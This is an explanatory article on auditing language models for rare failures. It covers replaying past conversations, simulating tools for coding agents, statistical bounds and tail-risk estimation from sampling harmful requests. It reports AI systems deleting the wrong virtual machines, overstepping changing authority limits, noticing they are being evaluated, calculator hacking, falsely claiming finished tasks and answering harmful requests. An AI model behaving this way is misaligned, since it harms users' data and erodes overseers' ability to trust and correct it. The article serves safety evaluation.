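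The results for coding agents are less reassuring. In the 54,218 replayed coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra's written reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of cases, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.76% in the original records, which came from several models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed this awareness, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, so written awareness doesn't explain the improvement. Awareness that Astra didn't write down could still explain some of it, since Astra puts less of its thinking into words.

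### Simulating tools for coding agents

Replaying a chat usually requires only the conversation so far. A coding agent also reads files, runs programs and sends requests over a network, and its next step depends on what comes back. The developer often can't recreate the environment as it was at the time. Giving an unreleased model access to live systems instead could cause the damage the developer wants to forecast, such as deleting someone's data.

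Williams and colleagues had another language model simulate the tools' replies, and tested this on the roughly 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using Codex. The simulating model could see the original conversation, so a command that also appeared there could get the same reply. It had a copy of the code as it stood at the time and could run commands in it. It could also look up past commands and their results, and had read-only access to network services.

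To measure realism, GPT-5.4 judged which of two endings to the same conversation was real and which was simulated. It mistook the simulated ending for the real one in 11.6% of pairs when the inventing model had no aids, and in 49.5% when that model had all four. A perfect simulation would score 50%. However, the researchers had adjusted the instructions for both models over eight rounds of this test, and a more capable judge might notice differences that GPT-5.4 missed. In the later system cards, with GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge, the figure was 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol's simulated work and 42.6% for Astra's.

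Realistic transcripts are useful only if the failure rates are also accurate. When researchers simulated GPT-5.4 on its own past coding tasks, the simulated rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones. In a harder test, OpenAI's simulation indicated that GPT-5.6 Sol would take seriously objectionable actions more often than GPT-5.5, and monitoring of its use by OpenAI's own staff then showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. The model could not find them, so it wiped three others and may have destroyed unsaved work.

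This is the best evidence that the method works for agents, but it isn't a pure forecast. Some of the replayed conversations came from staff who were already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so the simulation was partly based on real use of the model. OpenAI also cautions that results from its own staff are a poor measure of safety among outside users.

### Public conversations as a substitute

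Outside auditors could use WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead of OpenAI's private logs. It contains a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024, when volunteers got free use of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote.

Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 each regenerate the last response in 100,000 of these conversations. The estimated failure rates were off by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 when they used recent private conversations. If a failure's true rate were 10 in 100,000 responses, an estimate off by a factor of 2.44 would be about 4 or 24 in 100,000. Estimates from WildChat correctly predicted which of two models would have the lower rate in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would get 50%.

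Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, extended this to five OpenAI models and called the predictions "surprisingly accurate". That is fair given how old the conversations are. But the range that covers 95% of the predictions runs from about 11 times too low to 11 times too high. An auditor could use such estimates to tell common failures from rare ones, but usually not to show that a rate had doubled.

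Auditors can use old conversations to find failures that didn't exist when people wrote them. For example, GPT-5.1 engaged in calculator hacking on replayed WildChat conversations at about the same rate as in real use.

WildChat is much weaker for work that involves tools. In six categories that Sheahan and Carroll consider most relevant to agents, including false claims to have finished a task, the errors were about 37 times as large as in the other categories. About two-thirds of the conversations in their sample had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted of a single greeting.

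Auditors also can't see most commercial models' written reasoning. In the original study, the average error in the categories of misaligned behaviour rose from 2.5 to 3.1 when graders worked without it, which could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that the effect varied by category. The error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, presumably because a confident answer looks the same whether or not the model had doubts.

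WildChat is public, so it can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll collected responses to 10,000 of its prompts from 15 models made by four developers and asked GPT-5.4 whether it saw anything misaligned in each. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for provoking serious misbehaviour in invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those models in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll warn that both rankings may mainly reflect everyday faults such as making things up. GPT-5.4 might also favour other OpenAI models. Using OpenAI's o3 as the judge instead hardly changed the order, but both judges could share the same bias.

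### What past conversations cannot contain

Replaying old conversations could expose calculator hacking because it was a new response to an ordinary request, but replay can't expose a failure that depends on a request nobody made of the older model. People, including some who had no use for the older model, give a more capable one harder and riskier work. If GPT-5.2 could not run a company's accounts, few people would have asked it to, so few of its conversations would help show how GPT-5.4 handles that request.

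New tools have the same effect. A replayed conversation has no natural place for a connection to a bank or an email account that didn't exist at the time. Williams and colleagues warn that their good results came from a series of fairly similar models, and are not evidence that the method would still work after a sudden change in what a model can do. They suggest sampling more heavily where failures are likely, but this doesn't help if no old conversation would provoke the failure.

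OpenAI faced this problem in September 2026, when it launched agents called dots. Each dot has its own cloud computer, runs continuously and can start work without a new request. OpenAI built new tests for them instead of relying on past use. In one test, a dot worked through a chain of related tasks while the limits of its authority changed, often without anyone telling it. It overstepped those limits in 8.6% of runs with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of runs with ten. None of the violations was severe.

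A replay of single responses would be unlikely to show such a pattern. Everything before the last response comes from the older model, so the new model starts from decisions it didn't make. If it tends to make a small error early and build on it, the replay ends before it can do the building. Longer simulations added little in early trials, but those trials used chat models, and the results may not apply to agents that work unsupervised for days.

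Once people use a new product, its logs can supply realistic conversations for the next simulation. OpenAI's staff used dots before the public did, and OpenAI replayed 5,000 of the staff's requests to check how often its automatic reviewer blocks actions. Before the first release of a new kind of product, however, the only logs come from early testers, who may use it quite differently from the public.

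## What can be concluded when a review finds nothing

Reviewers who find no case of a failure can work out how common it could be and still have been missed, but they can't conclude that its prevalence is zero. Surgeons face the same problem with rare complications. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) warned surgeons who had reported no deaths from keyhole operations that a complication missing from their records could still happen to a later patient.

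### The rule of three

Suppose a failure has prevalence *p* and reviewers read *N* independent conversations. Each conversation has a 1 − *p* chance of being free of the failure, so the chance that all of them are free of it is (1 − *p*)ᴺ. The 95% upper bound is the prevalence at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ᴺ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *N* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is almost exactly −*p*, so:

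upper bound ≈ 3 / *N*

If a review of n randomly sampled items finds nothing, the upper bound on prevalence is about 3/n at 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the true prevalence were above that bound, a review of that size would have less than a 5% chance of finding nothing. For 99% confidence, the bound is about 4.6/n.

If a review of a million conversations finds no sign of a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is therefore 3 in a million. In the earlier example, with 100 million conversations a day, a failure at that rate would still happen 300 times a day.

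That example had three failures. A million conversations would practically always include the 1-in-1,000 failure, and would lack the 1-in-100,000 failure only about once in 20,000 reviews. For the 1-in-10-million failure, the chance of at least one case is:

1 − (1 − 1/10,000,000)¹'⁰⁰⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 9.5%

A review that finds nothing is almost no evidence that the rarest failure is absent. A reviewer who put the chance that it existed at 50% before the review should still put it at 47.5% afterward.

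These figures assume that reviewers recognise every case. If their recall is *r*, the bound becomes 3 / (*rN*), so 50% recall doubles it. The table shows the bound per million conversations when reviewers find nothing.

| Conversations reviewed | 100% recall | 50% recall | 20% recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 | 600 | 1,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 3 | 6 | 15 |
| 30,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

### OpenAI's detection threshold

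The rule of three works for a failure that reviewers can already describe. If the type of failure is unknown, they may see one case and not realise that it belongs to a pattern. Williams and colleagues therefore calculated a detectable-incidence threshold, the lowest prevalence at which their audit of real conversations with GPT-5.4 would very probably have detected a new type of misbehaviour.

They assumed that the audit would notice any new type with at least 10 cases among about 700,000 conversations, and that there were at most 10 new types. They accepted a 5% chance of missing at least one type above the threshold, which they split equally into 0.5% for each of the 10 types. The chance of missing at least one type can't exceed the sum of the separate chances, so it stays within 5% even if the types are related.

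The threshold *θ* is the prevalence at which a type has a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than 10 times:

Pr(fewer than 10 cases in *N* conversations, at prevalence *θ*) = 0.05 / 10 = 0.005

For a rare event in a large sample, this probability depends almost entirely on the expected number of cases, *Nθ*. Solving for it gives 20, so a type needs 20 expected cases before reviewers can be 99.5% sure of getting at least 10. Dividing by the sample size gives the threshold:

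*θ* = 20 / 700,000 ≈ 2.86 per 100,000, or 1 in 35,000

In the service with 100 million conversations a day, a failure just below this threshold would occur almost 2,900 times a day.

Raising the limit of 10 new types to 100 would move the threshold only to about 1 in 29,500. The assumption that the audit always detects a type with 10 cases matters much more. The table shows how the threshold changes if detecting a type takes fewer or more cases, with everything else the same.

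| Cases needed before the audit notices a type | Expected cases at the threshold | Threshold | Cases per day in the service |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.3 | 1 in 132,000 | 760 |
| 10 | 20 | 1 in 35,000 | 2,900 |
| 50 | 70 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 128 | 1 in 5,500 | 18,000 |

There is little evidence that 10 cases are enough. The audit's one known success was finding calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, which was the most common misaligned behaviour in the study. It must therefore have been more common than fabricated facts in GPT-5.4, which the study measured at 322 per 100,000. Even at 322 per 100,000, 200,000 conversations would contain more than 600 cases.

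Ten cases in 700,000 conversations are much harder to spot than 600 in 200,000, particularly if the ten are in different languages or on unrelated subjects. A developer could test whether an audit would catch so few by planting 10 cases of an invented failure among real conversations and seeing how often auditors who haven't been told about the failure report it. Repeating the test with different kinds of failure would show which kinds the audit tends to miss.

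The claim is also narrower than "no new failures". Reviewers counted a type of failure as new only if it fitted none of the 20 categories they already tracked, so they could have filed a new way of lying about tools under the existing category. They looked for misaligned behaviour, not new kinds of disallowed content, and reviewed only two weeks of conversations, from 12 to 26 March 2026.

OpenAI gives a lower limit in its June 2026 post about the method, writing that its experiments can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. The difference is reasonable because counting a known failure is easier than discovering an unknown one. At 1 in 200,000, a sample of 700,000 would contain 3.5 cases on average, and usually between 1 and 7. That many cases would normally be enough to show that a known failure exists, but far too few to show that its rate has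 doubled. OpenAI doesn't explain how it chose the figure, but it is close to the rate of about 1 in 233,000 that the rule of three gives for 700,000 conversations.

### Types that have appeared only once

Reviewers can also use the failures they did find to estimate how often unfamiliar ones will appear. I. J. Good published the method in 1953, having developed it with Alan Turing during their wartime work on German ciphers. It uses the number of types that reviewers have seen exactly once:

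chance that the next conversation shows a new type ≈ types seen once / *N*

We can see why by treating each of the *N* conversations in turn as the latest to arrive. A conversation would have introduced a new type only if no other conversation showed that type. The share of conversations that meet this condition is the number of types seen once, divided by *N*.

If reviewers found 12 such types in a million conversations, the estimate would be 12 in a million. The service would then have about 1,200 conversations a day with failures of types the review missed. A single type that common would almost certainly have appeared in the review, so these failures probably belong to several rarer types.

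The Good-Turing estimate does not measure severity, so the next new type could be a badly formatted date or a deleted database. The estimate also depends on reviewers noticing single cases. If they recognise a type only after seeing it 10 times, they will record no types seen once, and the formula will give zero however many types they have missed. They can also lower the estimate just by defining types more broadly, because merging two types that each appeared once leaves one that appeared twice.

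Comparing two separate reviews of the same material can indicate how much both missed. Ecologists use a similar method to estimate how many animals live in an area. Suppose two teams each find 20 failure types, and 10 of these are the same. Each team found half of the other's types, which suggests a recall of about 50% and a total of about 40 types. Together they found 30, so about 10 remain. This works only if the teams find types independently. If both notice the obvious types and overlook the subtle ones, as graders with shared blind spots would, their lists will overlap heavily and the estimated total will be too low.

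### The limits of testing in safety engineering

Engineers who work on aircraft and nuclear plants have argued about these limits for decades. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), Butler and Finelli considered a flight system that must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour flight. If failures occur at a constant rate, a system that just meets this requirement runs for an average of 10 billion hours, or about 1.14 million years, before it fails. Testing 10,000 copies at once would cut the average wait for the first failure to 114 years, and engineers would need to see several failures to estimate the rate well.

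Fixing bugs during testing doesn't avoid the problem. Butler and Finelli took data from an experiment in which each fix lowered a program's failure rate, and extended the trend to the point where the program would be reliable enough. Even if the program handled only one input a minute in use and testing ran 1,000 times faster, finding the last bug would take about 42 years.

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, explain that testing becomes less productive because testers tend to find the most common faults early, and the remaining ones appear more and more rarely. In one system's records, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold between the 40th and 130th failures, while the estimated average time between failures rose less than fourfold. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults caused an error only about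 once in 5,000 years of running.

Fixing a program can introduce a new fault, so engineers need another long period without failures before they can trust the repaired version. Similarly, retraining a language model can change its behaviour in unrelated situations, so a clean review of the old version is weaker evidence about the new one.

Requiring a very low failure rate is reasonable when many copies of a system run for a long time. Littlewood and Strigini cite a limit of one failure in a billion hours for critical aircraft systems. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

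Kalra and Paddock made a similar argument about self-driving cars in 2016. If human drivers have roughly one death per 100 million miles, the rule of three would require 300 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that the cars are no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need almost 14 years to cover that distance. If engineers changed the software during those years, they would have to justify counting the earlier miles.

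According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing but states that engineers can hardly ever use it to demonstrate extremely high reliability.

Testing takes less time for systems that engineers can test much faster than they are used. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system handled one input a month and each input took a tenth of a second to test, testing would take about 16 days instead of a million years. They left such systems out of their argument because engineers don't usually class them as real-time systems. A flight computer typically processes at least 10 inputs a second, and engineers can't reduce that rate much. A chat service also differs from a flight computer because developers can generate and grade millions of separate responses in parallel.

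Being able to run many tests doesn't remove all the uncertainty, however. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, a newsletter article looking back at their earlier argument, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) wrote that faster computers had made very extensive simulated testing possible. Once engineers can run enough tests, they have to ask whether they can trust the software that runs the tests and the method that decides whether each answer is right. For a language model, these are the simulated environment and the grader. Reviewing 30 million conversations instead of one million makes the calculated bound 30 times tighter, but it doesn't improve a grader that misses every case of a particular lie.

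The limit on what anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the available evidence and what engineers already know about similar systems. Littlewood and Strigini rejected the common reading that they had set a fixed numerical limit. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, although probably not in every case.

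### What prior evidence can add

The rule of three ignores everything reviewers knew before they started. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, argue that this wastes information. In their example, doctors know that an old contrast agent (a substance given to patients before a scan) causes a serious reaction in 0.15% of patients. None of the first 167 patients given a new agent has had this reaction. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8% for the new agent's risk, twelve times the old agent's risk.

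Winkler and colleagues instead started from a prior, a probability distribution describing beliefs about the rate before seeing the new data. Their prior had an average of 0.15%, matching the old agent's rate, with a 95% chance that the new agent's risk was below 0.75%. After 167 patients without a reaction, the 95% upper bound was 0.11%, about one-sixteenth of the bound calculated without a prior.

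Much of this improvement comes from the shape of the prior. The one they chose also implies better than even odds that the risk is below one in 100 million, which is a strong belief about a new drug. They also discuss a simpler kind of prior, which gives an upper bound of about:

3 / (*N* + *b*)

Here *b* works roughly like a count of extra cases without a failure. To match the old agent's average risk, *b* must be about 666, which gives a bound of 3 / 833, or 0.36%. Doctors who agreed on the prior's average but not its shape would therefore get bounds that differ by a factor of three. Both bounds are still much tighter than 1.8%, so the prior evidence is useful if the two agents are similar.

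A clean review of an earlier model is weaker evidence about a new model, because the new model can behave in new ways. Calculator hacking appeared with GPT-5.1, so anyone who relied on its absence from earlier models would have been overconfident. Suppose reviewers found no case of some failure in 10 million conversations with an earlier model, or in another million with the new one. The new conversations alone give an upper bound of 3 in a million on the new model's failure rate. Counting the earlier ones would lower it to 3 in 11 million, but only if they were fully relevant to the new model.

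The estimate also depends on which supposedly neutral prior is chosen. Williams and colleagues turned a count of zero into a forecast with a standard rule that in effect adds half a case. For zero cases in 700,000 conversations, this rule gives a rate of about 1 in 1.4 million, and another standard choice gives twice that rate. Winkler and colleagues show that such choices can matter a great deal when no cases have been observed, although they make little difference in many other problems.

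Knowledge of how a system works can be more persuasive than a large sample. If reviewers trust the access controls that keep an agent out of a payment system, they don't need millions of transcripts to know that the agent can't send money through it. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recommend making more use of evidence that a system is entirely free of a certain kind of fault. They also complain that nobody records how often engineers "prove" a property that later turns out to be false. Researchers have no comparable proof that a large language model will never produce failures such as flattery or lying.

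An upper bound can also mislead people who use it as a best estimate. Winkler and colleagues describe a newborn girl, Casey, who was the first baby to test positive for a rare disorder after about 13,000 correct negative results. When they used the rule of three's upper bound for the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder came out at about 2%, compared with about 5% when they used their own best estimate of that rate. The supposedly cautious figure made real illness look less likely. A reviewer could make the same mistake with a grader that had never raised a false alarm, by assuming the highest plausible false-positive rate and then dismissing the grader's first warning of a very rare failure.

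### Dependent cases and changing use

The rule of three applies only when conversations are independent, and they often aren't. Suppose reviewers examine a million conversations, 20 from each of 50,000 users, and a failure depends entirely on a user's settings, so that each user has either 20 failures or none. The review contains only 50,000 independent cases, so its upper bound is 6 in 100,000 instead of 3 in a million. Drawing conversations at random from the whole service avoids most of this problem, because few of them will come from the same user.

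Random selection within a short period doesn't help detect failures that come in bursts. If a faulty software update causes a failure on one day in 100, and those days are independent, a two-week sample has an 87% chance of including none of them. Collecting more conversations from the same two weeks would not change this. Butler and Finelli make the related point that failure rates that vary over time require even more testing than constant ones.

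Changing use weakens the bound in another way. Littlewood and Strigini stressed in 1993 that a program's reliability always refers to a particular environment, and that engineers had no way to convert results from one environment to another. Suppose a share *s* of future conversations involves a task missing from the review, such as managing a company's bank account. The overall upper bound is then roughly:

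(1 − *s*) × 3/*N* + *s* × (highest plausible failure rate in the new task)

If the new task makes up 1% of use and fails once in 1,000 attempts, it adds 1 failure per 100,000 conversations. That is more than three times the upper bound on the failure rate from a clean review of a million old conversations. Reviewing more old conversations would lower only that bound, which is already the smaller of the two figures.

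### When the unseen failure matters most

The expected harm from a failure is its prevalence multiplied by the damage one case does. After a clean review of *N* samples, a failure's expected harm could therefore plausibly be as high as 3/*N* times that damage. For very damaging failures, this can be larger than the harm from everything reviewers have found.

Suppose one failure occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations and does one unit of damage each time, for an average of 0.001 units per conversation. A second failure would do a million units each time, but reviewers have found no case of it in a million conversations. The upper bound on its rate is 3 in a million, so it could do up to 3 units of damage per conversation on average, or 3,000 times the harm from the common failure. The true figure may well be zero, but the clean review can't establish that.

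To show that the severe failure does no more expected harm than the common one, reviewers would have to lower the upper bound on its rate to one in a billion conversations. Even if the review caught every instance, this would take 3 billion conversations with no instance of the failure, which is the service's entire traffic for 30 days. A failure at exactly that rate would be expected three times in those 30 days.

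## Estimating failures too rare to observe

Very few auditors can review three billion conversations, but people who test language models have some advantages over surgeons and aircraft engineers. They can ask a model the same question thousands of times, alter the model so that it fails more often, and calculate how likely the original model was to give a particular answer. Researchers use these techniques to estimate tail risk, the risk from events so rare that ordinary samples seldom contain them.

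### One prompt, ten thousand answers

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token and usually picks one at random according to those probabilities, so it may refuse a request a thousand times and comply the next time. The elicitation probability is the chance that a fixed prompt produces a given behaviour. Safety tests often collect only one answer per prompt, which can't distinguish an elicitation probability of zero from one of 1 in 100.

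To find out how much such tests miss, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, took 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a public test set, without adding tricks for getting around safeguards. For each request, they first collected one answer by having the model choose the most likely token at every step, then sampled 10,000 random answers. They had a grader score all the answers. The table shows the share of requests that drew at least one harmful answer.

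| Model | One answer | 10,000 answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

The number of answers per request can also change which model looks safer. Llama 3.1 8B answered fewer requests harmfully than Qwen2.5 7B at first, but it answered more of them harmfully once each request had 1,000 answers.

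With 10,000 answers per request, even a very good grader could produce figures like these by mistake. One that wrongly flagged 1 in 10,000 harmless answers would flag at least one answer to 63% of requests that never drew a harmful one. OLMo's 17.9% suggests that the real error rate was lower. If the grader made mistakes equally often with every model, false alarms account for at most 17.9 percentage points of Llama 3.1 8B's 74%, so most of that figure is probably real. The flagged answers weren't all equally dangerous. One warned that fake passports are illegal, then listed general steps for making a fake passport.

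### Importance sampling

Sampling 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of computing power and still misses most failures much rarer than 1 in 10,000. Importance sampling is a standard statistical method that needs fewer answers. Angell and colleagues sample from an altered copy of the model that fails more often, then weight each answer by how likely the original model was to write it:

estimate = (1/*k*) × Σ [*p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)] × *h*(*x*ᵢ)

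Here *k* is the number of answers and *x*ᵢ is one of them. The original model would write that answer with probability *p*, and the altered model would write it with probability *q*. The value of *h* is 1 if the grader marks the answer as harmful and 0 otherwise. The probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anyone who can run both models can calculate *p* and *q*.

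Suppose the altered model writes 500 answers and 50 of them (10%) are failures. If the original model was a thousand times less likely to write each of those 50, each has a weight of 0.001. The original model's estimated failure rate is then 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. If the researchers had sampled 500 answers from the original model instead, they would have had a 95% chance of finding no failures.

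The main weakness of the method is that real weights vary. If one of the 50 failures had a weight of 0.05 instead of 0.001, the estimate would almost double, to about 1 in 5,000. The ideal altered model would produce only failures, in the same proportions as the original model does, so every weight would be the same. Nobody can build it without already knowing how the original model fails, so researchers look for a workable approximation.

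Angell and co-authors compared the model's activations for harmful and harmless requests to find a direction associated with refusing, much as researchers build a persona vector. They then partly removed this direction from the activations as the model wrote. Removing more of it produces more failures, but the answers become less like the original model's and the weights vary more.

Two adjustments keep the altered model close to the original. One blends the two models' probabilities for each token. The other has the altered model write only the opening of an answer and the original model write the rest. After the switch, both probabilities in the weight are multiplied by the same numbers, so only the opening affects the weight. The team compared different settings on 10% of the requests and used the best combination for all of them.

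The method matched direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Angell and colleagues got similar results for sycophancy and invented facts, using 20 leading questions for each. The advantage over direct sampling was largest for the rarest failures.

These results are good evidence for failures down to a rate of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison provides little evidence about rarer failures, because it left out every request that produced no failure in 10,000 directly sampled answers. For Phi-4, that was nearly three-quarters of the requests. The method gave one Phi-4 request an elicitation probability of 5 in a trillion, which is too low to confirm by direct sampling. Even the direct estimates are rough for rare failures. Ten failures in 10,000 answers are compatible with a true rate from about 1 in 2,100 to 1 in 540.

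### Different wordings of the same request

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold when another user words the request differently. Angell and co-authors had xAI's Grok 3 reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without asking it to get around any safeguards. Some versions changed the elicitation probability by several orders of magnitude. For Llama 3.1 8B, the estimate was about 1 in 8 million when the request was for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes, and 28% for the most harmful rewording.

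Direct sampling supported the general pattern. For each of 100 requests, the team collected 100 answers from Llama 3.1 8B to the original wording and 100 to the rewording with the highest estimate. The original wording drew at least one harmful answer for 11% of the requests, and the rewording did for 61%. The researchers had picked the worst of 25 versions, so a typical rewording would make less difference. Some versions also changed the meaning slightly. In one request, the user admitted to wanting to trick a shop into giving a refund, and Grok's rewording left that out.

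To say anything about prompts that nobody has tested, researchers need elicitation probabilities for a whole sample of prompts. If *F*(*τ*) is the share of prompts whose elicitation probability is no higher than *τ*, then for *n* new prompts from the same source:

chance that at least one exceeds *τ* = 1 − *F*(*τ*)ⁿ

For example, if 1 prompt in 1,000 has an elicitation probability above 10%, a set of 1,000 new prompts has a 63% chance of including at least one such prompt.

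Angell and colleagues tested this by using a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings to predict the risk in the other 70%. The predictions were close. But each request had 25 versions, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups. The test therefore shows that the formula works for new wordings of familiar requests, which is an easier task than predicting responses to new requests. The formula also can't predict anything worse than the worst prompt in the sample, because *F* is already 1 at that point.

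### Forecasting the worst prompt

A developer who has tested 1,000 prompts may want to know about the worst of the next 100,000. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate this by extending the trend among the worst prompts they have tested. They first convert each prompt's elicitation probability *p* into a score:

score = −log(−log *p*)

The score increases with *p*. A probability of 1% has a score of −1.53, 50% has 0.37 and 99% has 4.60. The score has no upper limit, so a forecast can extend it without ever giving a probability above 100%.

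The method relies on extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample. For many kinds of data, the logarithm of the share of items above a given score falls in a nearly straight line once the score is high enough. This share is the survival function, *S*. Jones and co-authors take the ten highest scores in their test and fit a line to them:

log *S*(score) = *a* × score + *b*

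The slope *a* is negative, because fewer prompts exceed a higher score. To forecast the worst of *n* prompts, they look for the score *Q* that one prompt in *n* would exceed. At that score *S* is 1/*n*, so:

log(1/*n*) = *aQ* + *b*

*Q* = −(log *n* + *b*) / *a*

The paper mistakenly prints this solution with a minus sign in front of *b*. The last step converts the score back into a probability, *p* = exp(−exp(−*Q*)).

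Suppose the slope is −2 and the line gives 1.1% for the worst of 1,000 prompts, which is a score of −1.51. Going from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 raises log *n* by 4.61, which raises the score by half that amount, to 0.80. The forecast for the worst of 100,000 prompts is then about 64%, so a model that looked fairly safe in the test would have at least one prompt that usually produces the failure.

The forecast depends heavily on the slope, which comes from only ten points. With a slope of −3 it would be 38%, and with −4 it would be 24%.

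Jones and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, tested the method on requests for dangerous information about 19 chemical and biological substances. A language model wrote 100,000 prompts about each. They used 100 to 1,000 of these prompts to forecast how likely the worst prompt in a set of 10,000 to 90,000 was to draw out dangerous information, then compared the forecast with the result for the actual worst prompt. They mostly measured the probability that the tested model would produce one fixed sentence containing a key fact, because they could calculate this without generating any answers.

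The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true worst-prompt risk in 72% of cases and too low in 34%. A simpler method, which assumed that the scores follow a bell curve, was too low in 72%. In a safety review, overestimating the risk is usually the better error because it leads to unnecessary checks instead of false confidence.

The average error on a logarithmic scale was equivalent to a factor of about 50, so some of the forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have missed by far more. But most of the probabilities were tiny, so even these errors averaged less than 2 percentage points. Larger tests made the forecasts more accurate: for the worst of 10,000 prompts, the typical error fell from a factor of about 140 with 100 test prompts to about 19 with 1,000.

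Whether a model produces a fixed sentence is a poor measure of harm, since it can give the same information in other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and co-authors sampled 100 to 500 full answers to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a keyword. In 75% of cases, they correctly predicted whether the worst prompt's elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Checking full answers for a keyword is closer to what a developer wants to know, although an answer can contain the keyword without being useful.

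The researchers also tested the method on ordinary use, where companies give a model different instructions for different products and some instructions might make it more likely to choose a harmful action. They generated 100,000 sets of such instructions and asked the model multiple-choice questions, such as whether it would accept a change that shut it down for a while. When no instructions in the test had pushed the harmful choice above 50%, the forecasts were off by 14 percentage points on average, compared with 18 for the simpler method. The improvement is modest, and a model's answer to a multiple-choice question may differ from what it does with real tools.

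Looking only at the worst prompt can also understate the risk. If 100,000 prompts each have a 1 in 100,000 chance of producing the failure, none of them looks dangerous, but there is a 63% chance that at least one will produce it. Jones and colleagues also forecast this combined risk, and their forecasts were typically off by a factor of about 20 when they used 1,000 test prompts.

All these forecasts covered prompt sets at most a thousand times as large as the test. Jones and co-authors expect the method to extend to billions of prompts, but a trend that is linear from 1,000 prompts to 100,000 may not stay linear up to a billion.

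### Random prompts and a single word

In 2024, Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton posed a different version of the problem, in which only the prompt is random. The model always picks its most likely next token, and the task is to estimate how often a random prompt makes it pick a particular token. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) compares Wu and Hilton's methods with a new one on probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion.

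Two of Wu and Hilton's methods apply importance sampling to prompts. For the rarest tokens, they often find no prompt that produces the token and return an estimate of zero. Another method splits each activation into two parts and combines parts from different prompts, so that 1,000 real activations yield a million artificial ones. It assumes that the two parts vary independently, but they often don't, and the method tends to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

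Parulekar and Liu instead break one very rare event into a series of more common ones. They start with a set of activations and measure, for each one, how far the target token is from being the model's first choice. They discard the furthest ones, copy the rest, vary the copies slightly and repeat with a stricter limit. If 10% of the activations pass at each of six limits, the estimated probability is 0.1⁶, or 1 in a million.

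The new method's estimates were less biased than those from recombined activations, but their errors varied more from one token to another. When Parulekar and Liu penalised high and low estimates about equally, the new method usually did best. When they penalised low estimates much more heavily, recombining activations did better because it tends to err on the high side. An auditor worried about a catastrophe might reasonably prefer recombining activations, despite its greater bias.

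These experiments were far simpler than a commercial chatbot. The models had between one and four layers, the prompts were strings of unrelated tokens, and the "failure" was a single token. The sampler can also produce activations that no text would cause. Even the reference figures are uncertain for the rarest events, since at 1 in a billion the benchmark's 4.3 billion random prompts would contain only about four cases.

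### Spending more samples on risky openings

*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) adapts a method from physics simulations to estimate failures in full answers without altering the model. The model starts many answers at once and pauses at intervals. At each pause, the researchers group the unfinished answers by how likely they seem to end in failure, then copy answers in the small, risky groups and drop some from the large, safe ones.

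Suppose there are 1,000 unfinished answers, each with a weight of 0.001, and ten of them, with a combined weight of 0.01, look risky. The researchers expand those ten to 500 copies, each with a weight of 0.00002. They cut the 990 safe answers to 500, which share the remaining weight of 0.99. If 25 of the risky copies and none of the safe answers end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 25 × 0.00002, or 1 in 2,000.

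Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average no matter how the answers are grouped, but better grouping makes it vary less from one run to the next. They group short openings by the model's activations and longer ones by the grader's score, because a few words rarely give the grader enough to judge.

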